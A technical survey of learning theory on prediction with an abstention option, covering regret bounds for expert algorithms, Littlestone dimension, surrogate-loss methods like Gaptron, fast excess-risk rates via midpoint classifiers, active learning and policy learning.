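Abstaining may help little when c is close to 1/2. In the earlier example of a million fair coin flips, abstaining at c = 0.4999 lowers the learner's expected loss by only 0.0001 per round, or 100 in total if it abstains in every round. Its expected loss is therefore at least 499,900, and its regret is at least about 299, compared with 399 when it must answer.

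The change between the two rates is gradual. Audibert describes the transition for losses whose power q approaches 1 as the number of examples grows, and the same pattern applies to prices. For example, if the discount shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), regret grows like T^(1/4). Once the discount shrinks as fast as T^(−1/2), regret grows like √T, and shrinking the discount faster does not change the rate.

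### Prices below one quarter

Theorem 9 does not cover prices below 1/4, and its formula cannot be right for very low prices. If abstaining is free (c = 0), a learner that always abstains has no loss, so its regret is never positive, but log N / (1 − 2c) equals log N.

Always abstaining can also be better in short games when the price is low but not zero. With 16 experts and c = 0.01, the best regret bound for Algorithm 1 is about 2.2. A learner that abstains in all of 100 rounds has a total loss of 1, so its regret is at most 1. Over a million rounds, however, its regret can reach 10,000.

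Some regret is unavoidable at any positive price. Suppose the environment flips a fair coin before the game to set the label for each of four kinds of question. The first time each kind comes up, the learner has no information about its label, so the learner's expected loss is at least c. With 16 experts, one of whom is always right, this forces a regret of at least 4c, or 0.04 at c = 0.01. The gap between 0.04 and 2.2 is large, so these arguments establish little about the best possible regret at low prices.

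### Prices that change from round to round

So far the price has been the same in every round. In practice it might vary, for instance because the person who takes over the difficult questions is busier on some days than on others. Neu and Zhivotovskiy therefore allow a separate price cₜ for each round t, which may be any number up to 1/2. Algorithm 1 needs no changes, since the price does not appear in any of its steps. With a fixed learning rate η of at most 1, it satisfies

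regret ≤ (log N)/η + (η/8) × (number of rounds in which 1 − 2cₜ < η).

The proof treats rounds with a low abstention price separately from those with a high one. In a round where 1 − 2cₜ is at least η, the learner's expected loss is at most the mix loss, as with a fixed price. In any other round, the learner still does at least as well as plain exponential weights, whose expected loss exceeds the mix loss by at most η/8.

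(The appendix of the paper compares η with 2(1 − 2cₜ) instead. That threshold relies on the same faulty inequality as the doubled learning rate for a fixed price. The threshold 1 − 2cₜ, which the main text uses, is correct.)

A few rounds with a high abstention price increase the bound by only a limited amount. Suppose a game has 16 experts and a million rounds, and the price is 0.5 in 10,000 rounds and 0.4 in the rest. A learning rate of 0.2, which suits the lower price, gives a bound of 13.9 + 250, or about 264. The best learning rate, 0.047, lowers the bound to 117.7. This is the same as the guarantee for a game of 10,000 rounds in which the learner must always answer, because the other 990,000 rounds add nothing to the bound. If the price were 0.5 in all million rounds, the bound would be 1,177.

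Often there is no clear division between cheap and expensive rounds. For such cases, Neu and Zhivotovskiy assume that prices close to 1/2 are rare. For some constants β > 0 and α between 0 and 1 (excluding 1), and for every x > 0, the share of rounds with 1 − 2cₜ < x must be at most

β x^(α/(1 − α)).

A larger α means that fewer prices are close to 1/2. The condition is modelled on Tsybakov's margin assumption about label probabilities, but it restricts only the prices, so an adversary may still choose the labels.

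Under this condition, the bound becomes (log N)/η plus a constant times T η^(1/(1 − α)). The first term falls as η rises and the second grows, and they are of the same order when η is (log N / T)^((1 − α)/(2 − α)). The resulting regret is of order

(log N)^(1/(2 − α)) × T^((1 − α)/(2 − α)).

| α | Largest share of rounds with 1 − 2cₜ < x | Growth of regret with T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | β (no restriction if β ≥ 1) | T^(1/2) |
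| 1/2 | βx | T^(1/3) |
| 2/3 | βx² | T^(1/4) |
| 9/10 | βx⁹ | T^(1/11) |

Prices spread evenly between 0 and 1/2 satisfy the condition with α = 1/2 and β = 1. With 16 experts and a million rounds, the best learning rate is about 0.022 and the bound is about 186. Making the game a thousand times longer multiplies the bound by ten, so regret grows more slowly than √T even though some prices are arbitrarily close to 1/2.

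The same method works for forecasts under a loss |Y − g|^q whose exponent q changes from round to round, with q − 1 replacing 1 − 2cₜ. Neu and Zhivotovskiy note that this can be seen as answering an open question of Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth, who asked whether rates between log N and √(T log N) are possible for suitably curved losses.

### Adapting to prices not known in advance

The best learning rate depends on all the prices, which the learner may not know when the game begins. Neu and Zhivotovskiy's Algorithm 2 starts with a high rate and lowers it only when the prices require it. It keeps a counter d and a learning rate η, both initially 1. In each round it does the following.

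1. Answer or abstain by the same rule as Algorithm 1.
2. Observe the label and the price cₜ.
3. If η is at least 1 − 2cₜ, add 1 to d.
4. Set η to √(log N / d), or to 1 if that is smaller.
5. Recompute every expert's weight as exp(−η × the expert's mistakes so far).

The learner can decide whether to abstain before seeing the price. Step 5 applies the new rate to all past mistakes, so lowering η also reduces the penalties for early mistakes.

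If the price is fixed, the learning rate soon stops changing. With 16 experts and c = 0.4, the counter rises in each of the first 69 rounds, which lowers η to 0.199. The learning rate then stays constant because it is below 1 − 2c = 0.2. The regret bound is about 17.4, compared with 13.9 for a learner that is given the price in advance and uses a rate of 0.2 from the start.

For changing prices, let R* be the smallest value that the bound for a fixed learning rate can take when someone who knows all the prices chooses η. Theorem 8 states that the regret of Algorithm 2 is at most

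(15/8) R* + (5/4) √(log N).

The proof of the factor 15/8 relies on the two terms of the bound being equal at the best learning rate, but the second term can be smaller than the first. Correcting this error raises the factor from 1.875 to about 1.89. In the example with 10,000 expensive rounds, R* is 117.7, so Algorithm 2 has a regret of at most about 225, even though it is not given the number or timing of these rounds in advance.

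van der Hoeven also extends the AdaHedge proof to changing prices. In each round, the saving from abstention has to cancel a term η r(1 − r), where r is again the share of the weight on wrong experts. It does so whenever 1 − 2cₜ is at least η. In each of the other rounds, at most η/4 remains, because r(1 − r) is never more than 1/4. For every η > 0, therefore,

regret ≤ (log N)/η + (η/4) × (number of rounds in which 1 − 2cₜ < η) + (4/3) log N + 2.

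The bound holds for all values of η at once, so the learner again doesn't need to know the prices. If all prices stay below a fixed number less than 1/2, then for a small enough η there are no expensive rounds, and the regret is constant in T. In the example with 10,000 expensive rounds, the bound is about 172, lower than the 225 for Algorithm 2. With a fixed price, AdaHedge's additional terms can make its bound larger than Algorithm 2's. For 16 experts at c = 0.4, AdaHedge's bound is 19.6 and Algorithm 2's is 17.4.

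## Many labels, infinite classes and guarantees for a single run

The bounds so far apply to expected loss, with two labels and a finite list of experts. Neu and Zhivotovskiy also extend their algorithm to more than two labels and to some infinite classes of experts, but they leave open whether a similar bound holds for the loss in a single run. Later work proved such a bound and also removed the need for abstention by using a different loss for the comparator.

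### More than two labels

Suppose there are K possible labels, such as "dry", "rain" and "snow". The learner adds up the weight behind each label, and p* is again the largest share. With three or more labels, p* can be below 1/2, which makes 2(1 − p*) greater than 1. The learner therefore abstains with probability min(1, 2(1 − p*)) and otherwise predicts the label with the most weight.

This learner always abstains when no label has half the weight. If three labels have 40, 30 and 30 percent of the weight, following a randomly drawn expert leads to an error with probability at least 0.6, whichever label is correct, while abstaining incurs a loss of less than 0.5.

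Theorem 12 of the paper gives the same regret bound for K labels as for two. The mix loss depends only on r, the share of the weight on experts who turn out to be wrong, so it doesn't matter which wrong labels they chose. The proof only has to show that the learner's expected loss still never exceeds the mix loss.

- If the top label has at least half of the weight and is correct, then r = 1 − p* and the learner's expected loss is 2cr, exactly as with two labels.
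- If the top label has at least half of the weight and is wrong, the learner's expected loss depends only on p* and is at most the mix loss for r = p*. The true r may be larger, because experts who chose other wrong labels also count, and that only raises the mix loss.
- If no label has half of the weight, the learner loses c. More than half of the weight is on wrong experts, and the mix loss is already at least c when r = 1/2.

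For example, let c = 0.4 and η = 0.2, and suppose the top label has 60 percent of the weight and is wrong. The learner's expected loss is 0.52. The mix loss is 0.576 if the correct label has all of the other 40 percent, and 0.783 if it has only 20 percent.

With η = 1 − 2c, the regret is therefore at most log N / (1 − 2c) for any number of labels. Theorem 12 states a bound half as large, but it uses the doubled learning rate, which is slightly too large. The abstention cost c must still be below 1/2, even though a random guess among K > 2 labels is wrong more often than a coin flip, because the environment can use only two of the labels and the lower bound for two labels then applies.

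### Infinite classes of rules

With infinitely many experts, log N is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee. Yet some infinite classes are easy to learn. One example is the class of singletons, where the questions are numbered and rule i answers 1 to question i and 0 to every other question. The class has one rule for every whole number, but any two rules disagree on only two questions.

The Littlestone dimension L measures how hard a class is. It is the largest number of questions the environment can ask, choosing each one in light of the earlier labels, such that some rule in the class fits whatever labels it reveals. The singletons have L = 1. The environment can ask question 5 and reveal either label, but after a 1 only rule 5 fits, and that rule determines every later label. *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning* (2026) uses a finite version of this class as its example of dimension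 1. If each rule may answer 1 to up to three questions, L is 3.

A simple-looking class can have infinite dimension. Suppose the questions are numbers between 0 and 1, and each rule labels numbers above some threshold 1 and those below it 0. The environment can always choose the midpoint of the interval where the threshold may still lie as the next question, so either label leaves some rules that fit. If it picks each label by a fair coin flip, the learner's expected loss is at least c per round, while some threshold makes no mistakes. Over a million rounds at c = 0.49, the expected regret is at least 490,000, so abstention does not help.

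For a finite L, Neu and Zhivotovskiy use a result of Shai Ben-David, Dávid Pál and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, who replaced the infinite class with a finite set of experts. Their construction starts from Nick Littlestone's algorithm for the case where some rule is always right. The algorithm keeps a list of the rules that fit all the answers so far. For each question, it splits the list by the label each rule gives and predicts the label of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. Every mistake lowers the dimension of the list by at least one, so the algorithm makes at most L mistakes.

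For each set of at most L rounds, one expert runs Littlestone's algorithm but reverses its answer in exactly those rounds, treating the expert's own answers as the correct labels. If the answers of a rule in the class were the true labels, the algorithm would err in at most L rounds, so the expert that reverses those answers matches the rule in every round. For the singletons, there are T + 1 experts. One always answers 0, and each of the others answers 0 until a particular round and then treats that round's question as the exceptional one.

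In general, the number of experts is at most (eT/L)^L for T ≥ L. Putting this in place of N gives Corollary 13:

regret ≤ the smaller of L log(eT/L) / (2(1 − 2c)) and √(L T log(eT/L) / 2).

With L = 3 and c = 0.49, the two expressions are as follows.

| Rounds T | With abstention | Without abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,030 | 4,540 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,370 | 52,400 |

The abstention column again uses the doubled learning rate. For a million rounds, however, the exact number of experts is smaller than the formula's estimate, and the largest valid learning rate gives a bound of about 1,005.

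These guarantees cover losses but not computing time. For L = 3 and a million rounds, the learner would need to keep weights for about 170 quadrillion experts. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) studies learners without abstention that avoid keeping such a list of experts by repeatedly checking whether any rule in the class fits a given set of labels.

Without abstention, the best possible regret is of order √(LT), without the factor log(eT/L). *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces* (Ashkezari and Ben-David, 2026) extends this result from two labels to any number. The logarithmic factor is necessary for some classes when abstention is allowed, including the singletons.

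An example with m questions shows why. All but one have the favoured label 0, with the same small bias of 1 − 2c as in the earlier lower bound, and one secret question has the favoured label 1. The learner needs on the order of log m / (1 − 2c)² labels for the secret question to identify it, because with fewer labels some ordinary question would look just as unusual by chance. Until then, each appearance of the secret question adds regret of order 1 − 2c, for a total of order log m / (1 − 2c). Abstaining on every question would be worse, since it would add regret on all m of them. In a long game, m can be almost proportional to T, so the regret grows like log T.

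Without abstention, the regret bounds improve when some rule is rarely wrong. If the best rule makes k mistakes, the optimal regret is of order √(kL) + L, according to *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*. When k = 0, this is of order L, however long the game lasts. Abstention therefore helps most when even the best rule often errs.

Many labels and infinite classes can also occur together. *Multiclass Online Learning and Uniform Convergence* (2023) shows that a finite Littlestone dimension is necessary and sufficient for learning with any number of labels, including infinitely many. Ashkezari and Ben-David describe a finite set of experts for this case, due to Steve Hanneke and colleagues. It has the same size as before, and for every rule in the class it contains an expert who makes at most L more mistakes than the rule. Running the algorithm for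 many labels on these experts gives

regret ≤ L + L log(eT/L) / (1 − 2c),

again with no dependence on the number of labels.

*Logarithmic Regret from Sublinear Hints* (2021) applies abstention to a different kind of infinite class. In each round, the learner picks a point in a ball and incurs a loss that is a linear function of that point. The centre always has a loss of 0, much as a coin flip always has an expected loss of 1/2, and abstaining gives a slightly lower loss than the centre. The total cost of the abstentions grows no faster than √T.

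### Bounds on the loss in a single run

Algorithm 1 may lose more in a single run than in expectation. Suppose there are two experts, one who always predicts 0 and one who always predicts 1, with c = 0.49 and η = 0.02. The first 55 labels are 0, and the labels then alternate between 1 and 0. From then on, the expert who predicts 0 has about three quarters of the weight, so the learner abstains in about half of the rounds. Over a million rounds, its total loss has a standard deviation of about 250, while the bound on its expected regret is 34.7.

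The variation does no harm in this example because the expected regret is about −3,100. In general, the learner's loss varies most when it abstains often, but each abstention also lowers its expected loss by 1/2 − c compared with a coin flip. Van der Hoeven and colleagues use this reduction to prove a bound that holds for single runs with high probability.

The starting point is the AdaHedge version of van der Hoeven's algorithm, which works without knowing the abstention cost. Its learning rate is log N divided by the sum of the mixability gaps so far. Even if the abstention cost is very close to 1/2, the regret is at most √(T log N) + (4/3) log N + 2. This version also allows experts to predict any number between 0 and 1, such as a probability of rain, and an expert's loss is the distance between that number and the label.

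Let b be the probability of abstaining in a round, and let B be the sum of these probabilities over the game. Compared with flipping coins, the abstentions save an expected total of (1 − 2c)B/2. In the earlier proof for AdaHedge, choosing η = 1 − 2c used up the whole saving. Choosing half of that value uses only half of the saving and leaves a negative term:

expected regret ≤ 2 log N / (1 − 2c) + (4/3) log N + 2 − (1 − 2c)B/4.

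The remaining task is to compare the actual loss with the expected loss. In each round, the variance of the learner's loss is b(1 − b)c² if the majority answer is right and b(1 − b)(1 − c)² if it is wrong. Either way it is at most (1 − c)²b, so the variances add up to at most (1 − c)²B. A standard inequality then states that, for any λ between 0 and 1, the actual total loss exceeds the expected total by at most

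log(1/δ)/λ + (3/4) λ (1 − c)²B

with probability at least 1 − δ. With λ = (1 − 2c) / (3(1 − c)²), the second term equals (1 − 2c)B/4, which the negative term cancels. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

regret in a single run ≤ (2 log N + 3(1 − c)² log(1/δ)) / (1 − 2c) + (4/3) log N + 2.

This is of order (log N + log(1/δ)) / (1 − 2c), as van der Hoeven and colleagues state in the main text of their paper. (The formal version in their appendix, Theorem 23, omits the best expert's loss, and its constants do not follow from the steps of its proof.)

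For 16 experts at c = 0.49, the regret is at most about 552 in 999 runs out of 1,000, however many rounds are played. Without the negative term, the bound would have to allow for the largest possible variation in every round. The usual Azuma–Hoeffding inequality would then add about 950 to the bound after a million rounds and 9,480 after 100 million, so the fast rate would be lost.

A learner that knows the abstention cost c can get the same result from Algorithm 1 with a learning rate of (1 − 2c)/2. In each round, its expected loss is then at least (1 − 2c)b/4 below the mix loss. The rest of the argument is unchanged, and the terms (4/3) log N + 2 disappear.

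### Random guesses in place of abstentions

Van der Hoeven found that, even without abstention, a learner can get a bound that does not grow with T if the comparator's loss is larger than its number of mistakes. His algorithm for this setting is called Gaptron.

In each round, the environment presents a list of numbers that describe the question, such as temperature and air pressure. The comparator is a linear model that computes a score for each of the K labels as a weighted sum of these numbers. The softmax formula then turns these scores into probabilities. The comparator's loss is the logistic loss, −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label. The learner's loss is still 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer.

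The logistic loss is a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the 0-1 loss that is easier to minimise. When a model gives each of two labels probability 1/2, its logistic loss is 1, while guessing by coin flip has an expected 0-1 loss of 1/2. A learner that guesses at random therefore has a smaller expected loss than an equally uncertain comparator measured by logistic loss.

Gaptron keeps a linear model and updates it after each label by gradient descent on the logistic loss. If the most likely label has probability p* above 1/2, Gaptron predicts it with probability p* and otherwise picks one of the K labels uniformly at random. If no label has probability above 1/2, it picks uniformly at random. With two labels, this gives the following losses.

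| Model's probability for the correct label | Gaptron's chance of a mistake | Model's logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| 0.49 | 0.755 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 3.32 |

The logistic loss is larger in every row. The difference plays the same part as the saving from abstention. Gradient descent has a regret of its own, which in each round can grow by an amount proportional to the learning rate and to the logistic loss. With a small enough fixed learning rate, the difference between the two columns covers this growth. The result is

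expected mistakes ≤ comparator's total logistic loss + K X² ‖U‖² / log 2,

where X is the largest length of the lists of numbers, regarded as vectors, and ‖U‖ is the square root of the sum of the comparator's squared weights. The last term does not depend on T.

Gaptron needs the random guesses. In the third row of the table, a learner that always gives the most likely label is certain to be wrong, and its loss is only 0.03 below the logistic loss. Sakaue, Bao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Online Structured Prediction with Fenchel–Young Losses and Improved Surrogate Regret* that this margin shrinks to zero as the probability approaches 1/2.

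The drawback of this approach is a weaker comparison. Suppose there are two labels, and in every round the best model correctly gives the likelier one a probability of 0.9. Over a million rounds, predicting that label gives about 100,000 mistakes, but the model's total logistic loss is about 469,000. The bound therefore allows the learner about 369,000 more mistakes than the comparator makes. Even if Gaptron's own model were equally good, its random guesses would bring its total to about 140,000 mistakes, so its regret measured in mistakes alone would grow in proportion to T. Neu and Zhivotovskiy's bound, by contrast, counts only the comparator's actual mistakes.

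Sakaue and colleagues improved the bound by changing the random guess. Their learner draws a label according to the model's probabilities with probability min(1, 2(1 − p*)), and otherwise gives the most likely label. The probability of a random draw is the same as the probability that the algorithm for many labels would abstain. This change removes the factor K from the last term of the bound, which becomes about 2.35 X² ‖U‖², compared with 1.44 K X² ‖U‖² for Gaptron. With 1,000 labels, the new term is about 600 times smaller. Sakaue and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound and extend the method to outputs such as rankings.

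*Non-Stationary Online Structured Prediction with Surrogate Losses* (2025) extends it to comparators that change during the game. But the constant bound depends on the learner seeing the correct output after every round. In *Bandit and Delayed Feedback in Online Structured Prediction* (2025), the bounds grow with T again when the learner sees only its own loss or receives the correct outputs late.

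## The same effect when the data are independent draws

Before Neu and Zhivotovskiy's online result, Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy found the same effect in data without an adversary. Their learner receives n questions with their labels, drawn independently from one unknown distribution, and must choose a single rule for answering new questions from the same distribution. If the rule may abstain for a loss slightly below 1/2, its loss approaches that of the best available classifier at a rate of about 1/n instead of 1/√n.

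### Excess risk and the slow rate

A classifier answers 0 or 1 to every possible question, so it serves as an expert. Its risk R(f) is the probability that it is wrong on a new example. The comparator f* is the classifier with the smallest risk in a given class, and the learner's excess risk is its own expected loss on a new example minus R(f*). Because excess risk is a loss per question, an excess risk of order 1/n corresponds to bounded total regret, and one of order 1/√n to total regret that grows like √n.

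Here the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d measures the size of the class. It is the size of the largest set of questions that the classifiers in the class can answer in all 2^d possible ways. The threshold rules from the previous section, which answer 1 only to numbers above some threshold, have d = 1 because they can give either answer to a single question, but none of them answers 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. Abstention did not help with this class in the online setting, where, unlike with independent draws, the environment could choose each question.

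The standard method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the examples. Its expected excess risk is at most of order √(d/n), and without further assumptions no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. *Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning* (2026) notes that this lower bound holds even if the questions always come from one uniform distribution and only the labels vary.

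ERM is slow when several classifiers have nearly the smallest risk but disagree on many questions. The examples cannot show which of them is best, and choosing the wrong one adds to the risk.

### Margin assumptions

Before 2019, researchers usually obtained fast rates by assuming that such ties do not occur. These assumptions concern the Bayes classifier, which gives each question its likelier label and so has the smallest possible risk.

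Massart's condition requires the label probabilities to stay away from 1/2. For some h > 0 and every question x,

|2 Pr(label is 1 given x) − 1| ≥ h.

For example, with h = 0.2, no question can have a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. In *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, Massart and Nédélec (2006) also assume that the Bayes classifier belongs to the class. They prove that, for h above √(d/n), ERM has an expected excess risk of order d/(nh), up to a logarithmic factor, and that no method can achieve a better order than d/(nh).

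Tsybakov's condition allows probabilities near 1/2 as long as they are rare. It has the same form as the earlier condition on changing abstention costs, with the left-hand side of Massart's inequality in place of 1 − 2cₜ. The resulting rates lie between 1/√n and 1/n. For example, at α = 1/2 the excess risk is of order n^(−2/3) up to logarithmic factors, which matches a regret of order T^(1/3) over T rounds.

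The Bernstein condition states directly what ERM needs. For some B ≥ 1 and some α between 0 and 1, every classifier f in the class must satisfy

Pr(f differs from f*) ≤ B (R(f) − R(f*))^α.

A classifier with nearly the smallest risk must therefore give nearly the same answers as f*. If the Bayes classifier is in the class, Massart's condition implies this with α = 1 and B = 1/h, because disagreeing with the Bayes classifier on an input raises the probability of a mistake there by at least h.

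All of these assumptions are hard to verify, and the requirement that the class contain the Bayes classifier is especially restrictive. Without it, the rate can be slow even when the labels have no noise. Suppose the class has only two classifiers, one always answering 0 and the other always answering 1, and each question is a random number that never repeats. Each number has a fixed label, so Massart's condition holds with h = 1. But if the labels follow no pattern, they look like coin flips to the learner. When one label is more common by a margin of order 1/√n, the learner cannot reliably tell which classifier is better.

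The Bernstein condition doesn't explicitly require the Bayes classifier to be in the class, but Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy know of no natural classification problem in which it holds when the Bayes classifier is outside the class.

### Fast rates from midpoints

In Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy's notation, p is the discount and not a share of weight, so the price of abstention is 1/2 − p. Their Theorem 2.1 states that, for any distribution and with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples,

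excess risk ≤ a constant × (d log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / (np).

As in the online game, only the learner may abstain. Up to logarithmic factors, reducing the excess risk to a tenth takes ten times as many examples, compared with a hundred times under the slow rate. The discount p plays the same role in this bound as the margin h in Massart and Nédélec's, but p is part of the problem's rules rather than an assumption about the data.

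The learner needs 2n examples and proceeds as follows (Algorithm 2.3).

1. On the first half of the examples, find a classifier g with the fewest mistakes.
2. Keep every classifier f whose error rate on the same examples is close to g's. The allowed difference is larger if f and g disagree more often, because chance then has more effect on the comparison.
3. For each f that is left, form the midpoint of f and g. It gives their common answer where they agree and abstains where they disagree.
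4. On the second half of the examples, compute the average loss of each midpoint, including the price of abstentions, and choose the midpoint with the smallest.

The classifier g is itself one of those kept in step 2. Its midpoint with itself never abstains, so the learner can also choose to answer every question. (For discounts above 1/4, the algorithm uses p = 1/4.)

The result depends on an exact formula for the risk of a midpoint. Where f and g agree, the midpoint has the same loss as both. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so their average loss is 1/2, while the midpoint pays 1/2 − p. Therefore,

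risk of the midpoint = (R(f) + R(g))/2 − p Pr(f differs from g).

Suppose f is wrong on 20.0 percent of questions and g on 20.1 percent, and they disagree on 10 percent. With p = 0.01, the midpoint has a risk of 0.2005 − 0.001 = 0.1995, lower than either classifier's. The learner would need on the order of 100,000 examples to find out that f is better than g, but it doesn't need to find this out if it uses the midpoint.

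The general argument is equally short. Let u be the probability that f and g disagree. Only about un of the n examples help to compare them, and the difference between their numbers of mistakes fluctuates by about √(un). Classifiers that look nearly as good as the best can therefore have an excess risk of about √(u/n). Leaving out constants and the dependence on d, this gives

excess risk of the midpoint ≤ √(u/n) − pu ≤ 1/(4pn).

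The second inequality holds for every u because the right side minus the middle is the square of √(pu) − 1/(2√(pn)). With a million examples and p = 0.01, the two terms are as follows.

| Probability of disagreement, u | Uncertainty, √(u/n) | Saving, pu | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | −0.009 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 0.0025 | 0.00005 | 0.000025 | 0.000025 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 0.000009 |

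The saving from abstention exceeds the uncertainty when near-best classifiers disagree often, and when they seldom disagree, it matters little which one the learner uses. The worst case is in between, at u = 0.0025, where the excess is 0.000025, far below the 0.001 that a learner without abstention may face. Step 4 adds another error because the learner chooses among midpoints on limited data, but that error also grows like √(u/n), so the saving offsets it in the same way.

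Unlike the online algorithm, this learner needs no random numbers, because the distribution of new questions does not respond to its answers.

Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy prove the theorem by treating abstention as a forecast of 1/2 under a curved loss. In *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021) use the formula for the midpoint directly, which gives a simpler algorithm that does not split the examples. They also work out explicit constants, which are large. For threshold rules, when abstaining counts as a loss of 0.49, their bound guarantees an excess risk of at most 0.01 with 95 percent confidence only with at least about 420 million examples. The theorem therefore describes how fast the excess risk shrinks but gives little guidance on how many examples a learner needs in practice.

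Computing time is another obstacle, because Step 1 requires an exact empirical risk minimiser, which is hard to compute for many classes even when some classifier makes no mistakes.

### Replacing abstentions with coin flips

A learner that must answer in the end can still run the algorithm and flip a fair coin wherever the chosen midpoint abstains. The discount then disappears from the formula, and the risk is exactly the average of R(f) and R(g). Since both classifiers are near the best, the excess risk is at most of order

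√( (d log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n ),

which is the usual rate for ERM apart from the logarithmic factor (Proposition 2.4). Using the algorithm therefore costs little even if nobody pays the discount, and the abstentions show which questions are responsible for the slow rate.

If the data satisfy the Bernstein condition, the learner with coin flips gets the same faster rate as ERM, with no advance information that the condition holds (Proposition 2.6). Under Massart's condition, with the Bayes classifier in the class, its excess risk is of order d/(nh) and its probability of abstaining is of order d/(nh²), up to logarithmic factors. This probability goes to zero as n grows because any two near-best classifiers must then agree on almost all questions.

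### Fast rates without any abstention

Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy also use the abstaining learner to build a learner that always answers and uses no coin flips. This requires Massart's condition with a known h. The Bayes classifier need not be in the class, but the class must have a finite combinatorial diameter D, the largest number of questions on which two of its classifiers can disagree. For example, the class of all rules that answer 1 to at most three questions has D = 6.

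The learner runs the abstaining algorithm with p = h/2 on two thirds of its examples. The resulting midpoint abstains on at most D questions. For each of these, the learner adopts the label that appears most often with that question in the last third of the examples.

Under Massart's condition, the likelier label is wrong with probability at most (1 − h)/2. This equals 1/2 − p for p = h/2, so giving the likelier label adds no more to the loss than abstaining would. The learner may misjudge which label is likelier, but with only D questions to settle, the total effect is small. With probability at least 1 − δ, Theorem 3.2 gives

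excess risk ≤ a constant × (d log(n/d) + D + log(1/δ)) / (nh).

The final classifier may lie outside the class, since it can combine answers from two classifiers with labels taken from the data. This freedom is essential because a learner restricted to classifiers from the class can have a slow rate even with noise-free labels and a finite diameter, as Shai Ben-David and Ruth Urner had shown.

The next table gives the best known rates for learners that must always answer, without logarithmic factors.

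| Noise in the labels | Bayes classifier in the class | Not in the class, finite D | Not in the class, infinite D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | d/n | D/n | 1/√n |
| Bounded by Massart's condition | d/(nh) | D/(nh) | 1/√n |
| Unrestricted | √(d/n) | √(d/n) | √(d/n) |

If the learner can abstain at a loss of 1/2 − p, the rate is d/(np) in every cell of the table. Many natural classes, including the threshold rules, have infinite diameter D, so the last column often applies in practice. A learner that must answer, and that assumes nothing about the distribution of the questions or whether the class contains the Bayes classifier, can achieve a rate of 1/n only if D is finite and h is positive.

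### Fewer labels in active learning

In many applications, questions are plentiful but labels are expensive. For example, a hospital may have millions of scans but few doctors to label them. In active learning, the learner sees unlabelled questions and decides which labels to request. If a threshold rule fits all labels perfectly, binary search finds it to within an error of ε with about log(1/ε) labels, instead of the 1/ε that a learner needs if it cannot choose which labels to get.

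Noise can remove this advantage. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy give an example with a single question, whose label is 1 with probability either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. A learner that must answer needs on the order of 1/ε² labels to find out which. A learner that abstains requests no labels and has an excess risk of ε − p, which is less than ε.

For general classes, their active learner keeps a list of candidate classifiers and works in rounds. In each round, it draws twice as many unlabelled questions as in the round before, requests labels only for those on which the candidates disagree, and removes the candidates that made too many mistakes. It then measures how far apart the remaining candidates are.

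- If two of them still disagree on a large share of questions, the learner stops and returns a midpoint. The saving from abstention is then so large that the midpoint has a smaller risk than the best classifier in the class.
- If all candidates are close together, the learner continues. The share of questions on which any of them disagree is now small, so the next round needs few labels even though it draws more questions.

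The second step needs an assumption, because many classifiers that are close in pairs may together disagree on a large set of questions. The disagreement coefficient θ measures how large this set can be relative to the distance between the classifiers. It is at most 2 for threshold rules. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner reaches an excess risk of ε after a number of labels of order

(d θ / p²) × log²( d / (pεδ) ).

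For threshold rules with an abstention cost of 0.49, the number of labels therefore grows like log²(1/ε), regardless of the noise. Lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies this number by at most 2.25, but can multiply it by 100 for a learner that cannot abstain. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy call such an improvement exponential savings. The factor 1/p² is nearly unavoidable, because a much smaller factor would contradict known lower bounds for learners that must always answer under Massart's condition. Replacing each abstention with a coin flip turns an abstaining learner into one of these.

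The algorithm must search over whole classes of classifiers, which can take too long in practice. Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, developed the first computationally efficient active learner for this setting. It abstains only on questions where the label is close to a fair coin flip, a property they call proper abstention. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the learner achieves this by answering unless it is sure that abstaining is best. Replacing the abstentions with coin flips raises the loss by at most p times the probability of such a question.

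### Choosing treatments instead of labels

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the midpoint method to decisions such as which patients should receive a drug. The data contain each patient's characteristics, the treatment given (1 for the drug, 0 for none) and an outcome between 0 and 1, where higher is better. A policy uses the characteristics to assign each patient a treatment, and its value is the average outcome it would produce. The comparator is the best policy in a class of VC dimension d.

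Unlike in classification, the data never show whether a decision was right, because each patient's outcome is observed under only one of the two treatments. If the probability of receiving each treatment is known, as in a randomised trial, the learner can correct for this by dividing each outcome by the probability of the treatment the patient received. An outcome from a treatment with probability 0.25 then counts four times, to make up for similar patients who received the other treatment.

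When a policy abstains, it receives the average of the two possible outcomes plus a bonus p. The algorithm is otherwise the same. It finds near-best policies on half of the data, abstains where they disagree with the policy that looked best, and chooses among the results on the other half. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret, which here is an average per patient, is at most of order

(d log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / (κ² np),

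where κ is a lower bound on the probability of each treatment for every patient. If some patients had only a 10 percent chance of getting the drug, the factor 1/κ² is 100, compared with 4 in a trial that assigns treatments by a fair coin. If the probabilities are unknown, the learner has to estimate them along with the expected outcomes. The rate of 1/n survives, up to logarithmic factors, as long as both estimation errors shrink at least as fast as n^(−1/4).

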